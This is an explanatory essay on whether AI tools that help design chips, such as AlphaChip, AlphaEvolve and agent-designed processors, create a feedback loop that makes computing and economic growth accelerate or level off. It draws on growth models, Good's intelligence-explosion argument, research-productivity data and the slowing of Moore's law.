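# Computers That Help Design Better Computers: Does the Feedback Loop Make Economic Growth Accelerate or Level Off?

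## What is the design loop, and what would accelerating or levelling growth look like?

The design loop is the feedback in which better computers help people produce still better computers. Engineers use software to design chips, the chips run more capable software, and engineers use that software to design the next chips. AI systems now do part of the design work, which has revived an old question in economics about whether the loop can make growth accelerate, first in computing and then in the wider economy, or whether it produces a period of fast progress that eventually levels off.

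Google designs its own AI processors, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and uses AI that runs on them to help design later ones. AlphaChip, a program from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, does some of the floorplanning, the laborious step of deciding where each block of circuitry should sit on a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* explains that the program treats a layout like a game, placing one component at a time on a blank grid, and improves as it completes more layouts. Every generation of TPU since 2020 has used AlphaChip layouts, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. TPUs also run Gemini, Google's family of large language models, which powers AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a counterintuitive circuit design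 from this agent that was efficient enough to go straight into the silicon of the next TPUs.

The loop is less direct than Dean's phrase suggests. AlphaChip arranges blocks and AlphaEvolve reworked a circuit, so a turn of the loop doesn't end with an improved version of the program that started it. When Google was on its sixth generation of TPUs, Tom's Hardware noted that AlphaChip handled only a limited set of blocks and that people still did most of the work. The loop exists, but it is much harder to determine how strong it is.

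### Better hardware, better software and more machines

Progress can enter the loop through hardware or software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define hardware advances as whatever raises the quality or quantity of computing equipment. They define software advances as improvements in data, algorithms, code and research methods, including ways to get more out of existing chips. Software gains can be very large, and are usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the improvement between 2019 and 2026 at a factor of 700, judged by the training it takes to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

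A developer who wants more computing power can wait for a better chip or buy more of the current one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accordingly splits the hardware side into two loops: AI that designs better chips, and AI with robots that builds more of them. Economists have good reason to care about this split, which Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) explains with office equipment. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once for all of them to use it. A chip design is like the spreadsheet, while every extra chip, like every extra computer, needs its own share of factory time, materials and electricity.

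Output could grow exponentially without better designs or any other new ideas if robots could build and run everything that goes into making robots and chips. Twice as many robots would then build twice as many new ones. Forethought makes this argument, leaving aside shortages of raw materials, and adds that any improvement in the robots would push growth above exponential. But new chip factories take years to build, while a developer can train a new AI model in about three months.

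### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

If a quantity, such as the speed of a chip or the income of a country, starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, its later path depends on whether that growth rate rises, falls or stays the same.

Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays constant and each doubling takes the same time, here about 35 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Under logistic growth, the S-curve, the percentage rate shrinks as the quantity nears a ceiling. The philosopher Toby Ord gives equations for all three in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). With A for the level and k for a constant, exponential growth means that A rises at the rate kA. Raising A to any power above 1, as in kA², gives hyperbolic growth. Subtracting a drag, as in kA − kA²/K,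 gives the S-curve with its ceiling at K, because the drag is small at first but eventually cancels the growth completely.

The table shows the three curves with the same starting level and rate, using kA² for the hyperbola and a ceiling of 4 for the S-curve.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
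| 40 | 1.97 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.21 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| 100 | 3.31 | 7.39 | no value |
| 200 | 3.94 | 54.60 | no value |

The curves are about 3% apart after ten years and far apart after forty, so it is hard to predict from a short run of data which one growth will follow.

The hyperbolic column stops because the equation reaches infinity in year 50. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and the endless series adds up to exactly 50. No real quantity does this, and Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a physical quantity will go to infinity. People who use these models expect some limit to take over first, so the infinite date is mostly a sign that the equation has left something out. A hyperbola can still describe growth correctly for a while, and that period may cover an enormous range of growth if the limit is far away.

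Below, "explosive growth" means world output growing by more than 30% a year, a pace the hyperbola in the table passes around year 46. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any growth faster than exponential, whatever its current pace. Growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic or passing the 30% threshold, as when an economy's growth rate rises from 2% to 3% over fifty years. Ord shows that some curves eventually grow faster than every exponential yet never reach infinity at a finite date. For example, if A rises at the rate A log A, it grows as an exponential of an exponential.

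"Levelling off" is ambiguous too. A chip's performance can level off by reaching a ceiling. When economists say that a boom in growth levelled off, they usually mean that the growth rate fell back to normal while incomes kept rising from a higher base. Computing performance could therefore follow an S-curve while the economy keeps growing indefinitely.

### Why the richest economies have grown at about 2% a year

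Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Unless otherwise stated, GDP growth means growth after adjusting for inflation. GDP per person tracks average living standards. Jones reports that it has grown by about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years, enough to multiply income per person roughly twentyfold. Penn State's textbook chapter *Economic Growth* gives the same average for the leading industrial countries over two centuries. Economists call these countries the frontier because they have no richer neighbours to copy and must rely on new ideas to grow.

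Some of the 2% comes from plain increases in what goes into production. The rest shows up as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists add up the labour and machinery, work out how much output those should have yielded, and credit the remainder to technology and better organisation. For the United States since the 1950s, Jones attributes about 0.5 percentage points of the yearly 2% to more schooling and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work. TFP supplies the remaining 1.3 points. (Jones scales TFP as if all of it made workers more productive, which yields a bigger number than the usual measure.)

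Jones then splits the 1.3 points in a calculation that the review itself presents as back-of-the-envelope. About 0.3 comes from a better allocation of people and resources, for instance as discrimination kept fewer talented women and Black Americans out of skilled jobs. About 0.7 comes from the growing share of people who do research, and 0.3 from population growth, since more people means more researchers. Most of these sources are temporary, because neither years of schooling nor the share of the workforce doing research can rise for ever. On this accounting, the steady 2% growth is the sum of several one-off changes that happened to overlap, and it could fade without a new source of ideas.

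AI could be that new source, if machines can do the work of researchers, but history gives some reason for caution. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that none of electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors or the internet seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. Many of these inventions also automated part of the work of research. One reading is that the economy needed every one of them just to keep growing at the same rate, in which case AI may also sustain that rate without raising it.

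Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. Some raise it only while they spread, and the effect fades once everyone who wants the invention has it. Longer-lasting effects come from general purpose technologies, which keep improving and prompt further inventions, and from inventions that improve the process of inventing. A computer that helps design computers has a clear claim to be in the last group. But so did earlier research tools, and growth stayed near 2%, so being in that group is not enough to show that growth will accelerate.

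### Good's argument and two replies

The strongest version of that case goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This conclusion depends on the step repeating, so that the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is a better designer than the one before. Ord points out that the original leaves this repetition implicit.

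The logic is sound as far as the second machine, but beyond that it needs a premise about the size of each gain. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls this premise the proportionality thesis: a given gain in a designer's intelligence yields an equal gain in the intelligence of what it can design. If each gain is only half the size of the previous one, the machines keep getting better for ever, but their total improvement levels off towards a ceiling, as at the end of an S-curve.

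Economists have two main reasons to expect shrinking gains. One is diminishing returns to research: each further improvement tends to take more effort once researchers have found the easy ones. Jones reports that the research effort needed to double the density of transistors on a chip grew 18-fold over the forty-odd years from the early 1970s. The other reason is bottlenecks, or weak links, which are essential tasks or inputs that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. For example, an AI system may propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon and then have to wait for the computing power to run them. The bottlenecks listed by Chan and colleagues include limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs.

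Neither reply refutes Good, but they imply that the outcome he called unquestionable depends on an empirical question, whether the loop adds research capacity faster than research gets harder. There is also a serious argument that AI changes the balance. Better chips have long run better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, but people still did most of the designing, so a faster tool sped up only a small part of the work. As AI systems take over more of the tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback in AI research is getting stronger but is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself.

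### Faster computers, faster AI progress, faster economic growth

People who argue about the loop often conflate three claims: that computers will improve faster, that AI will improve faster, and that the economy will grow faster. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Cheaper and faster chips help AI developers, but AI progress also depends on algorithms and data, and a shortage of good training data could slow it even if chips keep getting faster. Faster software research does not guarantee more capable AI either. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without capabilities accelerating, for instance if capabilities were close to a hard ceiling. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI system might become very good at the kind of optimisation that improves AI systems but stay mediocre at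 most of the work people pay for. The loop would then speed up inside a few laboratories but have little effect on GDP.

The step from AI to the economy is the longest. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) suggest one reason in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their growth model, a better computer directly raises productivity only in the tasks that computers already perform, and the tasks people still do limit total productivity.

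Economic growth could also speed up without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky insists that the two are different theses, and cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of human brains. The economy in that model doubles every few months because workers become as easy to copy as software, yet no worker is smarter than a person. Growth could in turn speed up AI progress, since richer economies can pay for more research. Davidson and colleagues include this effect in their model.

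So each claim needs its own evidence. For computers, the evidence is what a chip can do per dollar or per watt, and how much research each gain took. For AI, researchers look at algorithmic efficiency and at measures of capability such as the length of task a system can complete, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as useful but flawed. For the economy, the evidence is GDP and TFP, and a real acceleration would have to keep growth above the old 2% after the first rush of investment and adoption has passed.

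## How do computers help design chips, and how much do they save?

Designing a chip means turning a description of what it should do into a layout that a factory can print. The work ends at tape-out, when the designers send the layout to the factory. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for an advanced AI chip. Software has done much of this work for decades, so AI's value depends on how much it adds to tools that were already good.

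### From a specification to silicon

Chip design starts with architecture, the stage when architects decide what processing units the chip will have, how much memory sits beside each one and how data moves between them. They test candidates in simulators, which estimate how fast a proposed chip would run real programs. *A Map of AI-for-Architecture Work* (2026), an appendix to an online Harvard book, traces the use of machine learning in architecture back decades. People still choose what the chip is for and which trade-offs to accept.

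Engineers then describe the logic in a language such as Verilog. The text looks like a computer program, but it describes circuits that all run at once. To add two numbers, an engineer can write a plus sign without working out which transistors will do the adding. Until recently, people wrote most of this code, but language models now write some of it.

Synthesis software converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. An adder can be small or fast, and the software looks for a version that meets the target speed. Engineers set the targets and rewrite the code when the software can't meet them.

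Placement and routing set the position of every gate and the path of every wire. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical commercial sequence. The software first positions the large blocks, called macros, many of which are memories. It then lays out the power supply, places the small ready-made gates called standard cells, builds the clock network that keeps the circuits in step, and draws the wires. Finally, it fixes signals that arrive too late. Engineers often arrange the macros themselves, and they decide when a late signal requires a change to the logic.

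Engineers verify the design throughout this process because they can't patch a fault in a finished chip the way developers patch a program. Simulators run the design on vast numbers of test inputs, and formal tools prove that certain errors cannot occur. People have to decide what correct behaviour is and which tests would expose a mistake.

After tape-out, software prepares the masks, the stencils that carry each layer's pattern. Light blurs patterns this small, so the software distorts the shapes in advance to make them print correctly. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used Google's coding agent to make its software for this step several times faster, according to *AlphaEvolve*. Engineers then run the factory's largely automated machines for months to build the chip layer by layer, and faster design tools don't shorten that time.

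### Why nobody lays out a modern chip by hand

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. Researchers were already working on programs for placement, which *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) traces back to the 1960s. The usual approach in that decade was to keep dividing the circuit and the chip area into smaller pieces until each piece was easy to solve. This was fast, but one bad early division could spoil the whole layout.

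In the 1980s engineers began using simulated annealing to lay out chips. The program makes a random change to the layout, such as swapping two blocks, and keeps it if the layout improves. It also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, though less and less often as the run goes on, which helps it escape from layouts that no single change can improve. Annealing gave good results but was too slow for the circuits of the 1990s. Some later programs model wires as springs that pull connected gates together, while RePlAce, a leading academic program, models gates as electric charges that push one another apart.

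Modern netlists have between millions and billions of nodes. Someone placing one node per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to place a billion, not counting the time to draw the wires.

Design teams grew even as their tools improved. Sunil Shenoy, a former senior vice-president at Intel, recalls in Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* that one or two engineers could design a chip forty years ago. A project now takes a large team several years. Companies used much of what automation saved to design more complicated chips.

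### How AlphaChip learns to place blocks

Mirhoseini and Goldie's team at Google trained AlphaChip by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. AlphaChip places the largest macro first. A neural network takes in the netlist, the partly filled chip and the next macro, and picks a grid cell for it. A mask rules out grid cells that are already too crowded. After the last macro, a conventional spring-based program places the standard cells, which the team grouped into a few thousand clusters to save time.

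The reward comes only at the end, and it is higher when the estimated wires are shorter and less congested. Mirhoseini and colleagues used estimates because training required hundreds of thousands of scored layouts, and a commercial tool takes hours, sometimes more than a day, to evaluate one accurately. They estimate the length of a connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the points it joins and adding the rectangle's width to its height. This takes almost no time to compute, but the training method works only as well as such estimates match the finished chip.

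*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor, AlphaChip took 48 hours without prior practice to approach the quality it reached in six hours after practising. In the original experiments, it took under six hours to produce layouts comparable to or better than those of human experts, while the best alternatives required experts to work for several weeks with existing tools. Google used 10 of AlphaChip's layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium (the sixth TPU generation) and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor.

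### The dispute over the baselines

The dispute is over which methods Google compared AlphaChip with. In 2022 another group inside Google wrote that well-implemented simulated annealing did better than AlphaChip. A team led by Andrew Kahng, the senior author of RePlAce, then built its own version of Google's method and published a critical assessment in 2023. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, reviewed both studies and accused the AlphaChip team of cherry-picking and irreproducible research.

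Goldie and colleagues reject the accusations. They point out that the journal *Nature*, which published the method, investigated and upheld it, and that Markov co-wrote one of the two studies under review and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Their technical objections are stronger than their points about motive. Kahng's team did not let AlphaChip practice on other chips first, and it used about a twentieth as many processes to gather training experience and half as many graphics processors as Goldie's team had. It also stopped some training runs early and tested on older manufacturing technologies, with larger features than AlphaChip was built for.

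Kahng's team addressed most of this in a later study by Cheng and colleagues. They started from the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, used ten times as many processes to gather experience as before, trained for twice as long as Google suggested and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. They compared the methods on nine combinations of design and manufacturing technology. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine and scored better on Google's own estimate in six. AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases.

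AlphaChip also used far more computing time than the alternatives. For one version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor, it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with roughly 900 for annealing and fewer than three for a commercial placer from Cadence, one of the two largest makers of chip-design software. Cadence's placer took 20 minutes and produced the shortest wires of the three. The estimate that AlphaChip optimises was also a weak predictor of the finished layout's quality. Among 30 fairly good layouts of Ariane, the estimate's rank correlation with final wire length was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and its correlation with the two timing measures was below 0.1.

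Google's best counter-evidence is a private, blind comparison from 2020. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Software licences prevent Google from publishing a proper comparison, and nobody outside the company has the full data behind the original paper. The growing number of AlphaChip layouts in real TPUs is also some evidence that it works, since a chip team has little reason to accept bad layouts to protect a research paper. AlphaChip probably works well on Google's own blocks, which resemble the ones it was trained on, but the public tests give no reason to think it beats the best conventional software elsewhere.

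The saving also looks smaller than "weeks to hours", because the human experts in Cheng and colleagues' study finished each layout in under 12 hours. Google's blocks may well be harder to lay out, but a company that already has good engineers and a good commercial placement tool has much less time to save on this step than the original comparison implies.

### Small gains in circuits and code

AlphaEvolve, the coding agent already in use on TPU circuits, works on a wider range of problems. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. This suits problems where a computer can check the answer. The agent found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and the change had to pass verification before it went into a TPU design.

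Google's first report on *AlphaEvolve*, from 2025, gives measured gains elsewhere in its computing system. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models, by up to 32.5%. It made a matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, so the routine must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. Saving 1% is still worth a lot of money because the training run is very expensive.

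Savings in engineers' time can be much larger. AlphaEvolve took days to optimise the same routine, a job that would have taken experts weeks. By May 2026 Google had also used it to find better rules for managing a cache, a chip's fast temporary memory, in two days instead of months.

Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, said this used to take eight people about ten months, PC Gamer reports. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics processor. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains that NVCell uses reinforcement learning to fix violations of the manufacturing rules, with a small penalty for each step it takes. Another Nvidia program, PrefixRL, designs arithmetic circuits that Dally rates 20% to 30% better than human designs. Both programs do narrow tasks,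 and the library needs redrawing only when the manufacturing process changes. Dally thinks AI is a long way from designing a processor without people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

The older feedback, in which better chips run design tools faster, continues alongside AI. NVIDIA runs design software on its Vera processor to develop its next processors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports 1.5-fold gains for a Cadence verification tool and a Synopsys simulator.

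### Language models that design whole chips

Most early work with language models covered one task at a time. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) lists attempts to write specifications, logic code, test cases and the formal statements that verification tools try to prove. In 2026 several teams gave agents the whole job.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that designed a working processor from a 219-word list of requirements in 12 hours, with no human help. The agent wrote the logic, tested and debugged it, and produced layouts ready for a factory. The processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz, but it scores only about as well on a standard benchmark as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, the same team's next version built an AI accelerator in 80 hours, according to a report cited in *CHIA*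 (2026).

Startups have since reported more competitive designs. In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models in robots and other small devices. Two human architects wrote the specification, and AI designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Based on measurements from the FPGA, the company projects that a version made on Samsung's 8-nanometre process would deliver 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Wallstreetcn reports that the design system can turn most specification changes into verified hardware within 48 hours.

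Frostbite, a processor that AI agents designed from scratch, followed in November. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, gives its performance per watt as 4.59 times that of an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in sequence. People chose the 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). On the other 15, Frostbite's performance per watt was still 3.83 times the simple core's, so tuning to the test explains only a small part of the advantage. However, a simple core is easy to beat, and the figures date from before anyone had made the chip.

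Verification may be the hardest part of chip design to automate. Earlier systems often let a language model write the reference that defines correct behaviour. If the model misreads the specification, it can produce both a faulty design and a test that the design passes. *AgentDV* (2026) avoids some of this by taking the expected behaviour of the chip's control registers from an engineer's table instead of having the model infer it. This covers only part of the problem, and the rest still depends on someone knowing what the chip should do.

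People also supply many of the ideas. Karandikar, a computer-architecture researcher at Berkeley, told Tom's Hardware that in one project the humans did the high-level thinking while the language model worked out the details. The project produced new logic, but on one heavily studied set of benchmarks it took 18 days to gain another 0.9%.

Investors are betting on much more than that. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). In November the company released a language model, and a variant of it powers the company's design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports coding scores and training costs but does not report any chips.

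### How much AI sped up OpenAI's first chip

The best-documented commercial case is Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom to run its language models. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance custom chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months because they start from the first hires in mid-2024. Tom's Hardware says the usual time is 18 to 24 months and notes that Broadcom saves time by reusing logic from earlier chips.

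AI seems to explain only part of how quickly the chip was developed. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) reports an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described giving the model components that engineers had already optimised. The model searched for better settings, which saved area and took weeks off the schedule. If a chip normally takes 18 months or more, saving weeks doesn't cut that to nine. OpenAI later credited AI with also shortening the rounds of design, measurement and verification, but didn't say how much time this saved at each stage.

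The effect on the chip itself is easier to determine. Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of two types of computing unit, one by 8% and the other by 10%. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the Nvidia systems in its comparison. These area savings are too small to explain the whole gap. OpenAI attributes most of it to an architecture that moves data around less, which was the engineers' idea. AI contributed more to the software. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on the chip than code by human experts.

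### What free, instant design could buy

If AI did all the design work instantly and at no cost, the gain would depend on design's share of the total time or cost. If that share is s, removing it leaves 1 − s, so the largest possible improvement is a factor of 1/(1 − s), a limit known as Amdahl's law.

| Design's share of the total | Largest gain from free, instant design |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
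| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The Jalapeño chip gives a rough idea of how much of a project's time goes to design. Its design took about 16 months, up to November 2025, and OpenAI plans to start deploying it 13 months later, at the end of 2026. Design therefore takes 16 of the 29 months, or 55%, and instant design would make the whole project about 2.2 times faster. But Shan and colleagues expect most of the production only towards the end of 2027. Measured to that point, design takes 16 of 41 months, and the largest possible speedup falls to 1.6 times. A chip with a slower, more conventional design phase would gain more from faster design.

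The saving per chip depends on how many chips the company sells. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600 million to $650 million, 50% to 70% of it labour. Sequoia is an investor in Ricursive, so it benefits if design looks expensive. If design costs $625 million and, for illustration, each chip costs $5,000 to make, a company that sells a million chips pays $625 per chip for design, and free design would cut its total cost by only 11%. A company that sells 10,000 chips pays $62,500 per chip for design, and free design would cut its total cost by a factor of 13.5. Cheap design would therefore matter most for specialised chips that nobody can currently afford to develop, and much less for the mass-produced processors that do most of the world's AI work.

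This calculation assumes that the chips stay the same. With instant tools, designers could try thousands of architectures instead of a few, and the best might be much better than anything a human team would have found. Amdahl's law limits how quickly or cheaply designers can deliver a given chip, but not how good the chip can be. Gains in quality so far range from a one-tenth reduction in the area of a computing unit to Frostbite's nearly fourfold advantage over a simple core.

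## Why did decades of computer-aided design give steady and not accelerating progress?

Moore's law is the longest record of the design loop. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling every year, and in 1975 he forecast a doubling every two years. The doublings took about two years each for some four decades, and then they slowed down. Engineers have used computers built from earlier chips to design later ones, so if faster computers were enough to make progress accelerate, each doubling would have taken less time than the last.

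### An 18-fold rise in research effort

The pace held because the industry kept putting more people and money into research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth in transistor counts with the research behind it, and finds that research effort rose 18-fold. It defines research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If that ratio were constant, a team of fixed size could keep transistor counts growing at a constant percentage rate, and a team 18 times as large would make them grow 18 times as fast.

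There is no good headcount of chip researchers going back to 1971, so the measure is based on research spending. In an earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of graduates the industry could have hired with its research budget. This measure includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to less talented researchers because they earn less.

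"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily by 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, compounded continuously. This is roughly the same as doubling every two years, or growing 41% a year with annual compounding. Research effort meanwhile grew by about 6.8% a year. After 43 years, chips had about three million times as many transistors, but it took 18 times as many effective researchers to sustain the same growth rate. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, halving roughly every ten years.

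The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted, because many of these companies also did research unrelated to chips. When Bloom and colleagues count only a share of each company's spending, based on how many of its patents are for semiconductors, effort rises 8-fold. For Intel alone it rises 347-fold, but Intel was a young company that did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that increase mostly reflects its own growth. Research productivity falls by a large amount in every version.

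These estimates already include the help researchers got from better computers. Bloom and colleagues point out that useful ideas from other fields would raise measured research productivity, and the same must be true of better design tools. A research dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971, yet the industry still needed 18 times the research effort. It would presumably have needed even more without the design loop, which may well have offset part of the rising difficulty, but not all of it.

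The pace was also regular partly because companies planned for it. Chip makers often treated the next doubling as a target, and Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to stay on schedule even if the underlying problems got harder at an uneven rate. Such a company can use better tools to meet the target with fewer people, which lowers its costs but doesn't bring the next chip out sooner.

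### Five doublings of chips for each doubling of effort

The data that show an 18-fold fall in research productivity also make chips look like one of the best fields for research. Economists define the returns to research, r, as the number of times a technology's level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Research effort on chips doubled about every ten years, and in ten years the number of transistors on a chip doubled five times. When effort grows steadily for a long time, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r for chips is about 5. It is about 7 with the 8-fold estimate of effort, and about 2.5 with Intel's spending alone.

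Bloom and colleagues express the same relationship through a number β, which measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. With A for the level of the technology, S for research effort and α for a constant, their equation is:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

For growth to stay constant, S has to rise just fast enough to cancel the fall in A^(−β). Effort must therefore grow β times as fast as the technology, so β is effort's growth rate divided by the technology's, and r is the inverse of β. For chips, β is about 7/35, or 0.2. The table shows their estimates of β for several fields, with r in the last column.

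| Field | β | Doublings for each doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy (TFP) | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Each doubling of transistors made the next one only about 14% harder, while doubling the productivity of the whole US economy would make the next percentage point of growth about ten times harder. Chips have the second-lowest β in the study, where β measures how quickly research gets harder as a technology improves. The only lower value is for one measure of cotton yields, which suggests that cotton research became easier. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the industry doubled transistor counts so many times. Demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

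Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on an early version of the study, objects to the word "harder" for this reason. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense. The step from 32 million to 64 million times the original density is far bigger than the first doubling, so it's hardly surprising that it took 25 times as many researchers (the early version's figure). The objection to the wording is fair, but exponential growth still required a research effort that kept growing.

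There are two better reasons to be careful with the estimate that r is 5. First, doubling the number of transistors isn't worth as much as doubling the amount of corn. If a chip's usefulness grew only with the square root of its transistor count, r measured by usefulness would be half as large. Second, the estimate comes from four decades in which research effort grew gradually. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that suddenly doubling the number of researchers could lead to more duplicated work and less talented recruits. An AI system that doubled the industry's research effort in a year might therefore produce far fewer than five doublings in return.

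### The end of easy shrinking

For decades, engineers improved almost everything about a chip by making its transistors smaller. Smaller transistors switched faster and ran on a lower voltage, so a chip could hold more of them and run at a higher speed without overheating. In the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer get both, because they could not lower the voltage much further without letting current leak. Yudkowsky dates the break in the trend for processor speed to 2004. Since then, performance has come mostly from better architecture and from splitting work among more processing units that run at once, according to *Moore's Law is not Dead* by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

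Transistors are also shrinking more slowly. Each new generation of manufacturing technology used to roughly double transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*, the interviewer puts the gain at about 30% for TSMC's step from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre technology and 15% for the step to 2 nanometres. Zhang says the current trend is around 20% per generation. The next full generation, A14, should be about 20% denser than the 2-nanometre generation and enter production in 2028, three years after it did. At that pace, density would take about 11 years to double. A13, due in 2029, adds only about 6% to A14's density, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

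*State of Moore's Law 2025* (2025) gives a much shorter doubling time of three or four years. Part of the gap may come from differences in what people count, since a company can also put more transistors in a product by making the chip larger or joining several chips together. Both methods use more silicon without making the transistors smaller.

Meanwhile, the cost of a new leading-edge chip factory has risen to more than $20 billion (*State of Moore's Law 2025*). Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles about every four years. Chipmakers could afford this while the number of transistors in a given area doubled every two years, because each transistor still got cheaper. When density takes more than four years to double, the saving disappears unless the factory also processes more silicon. Hutcheson (2025), who championed Moore's law for four decades,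 similarly argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of a given area of silicon is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it.

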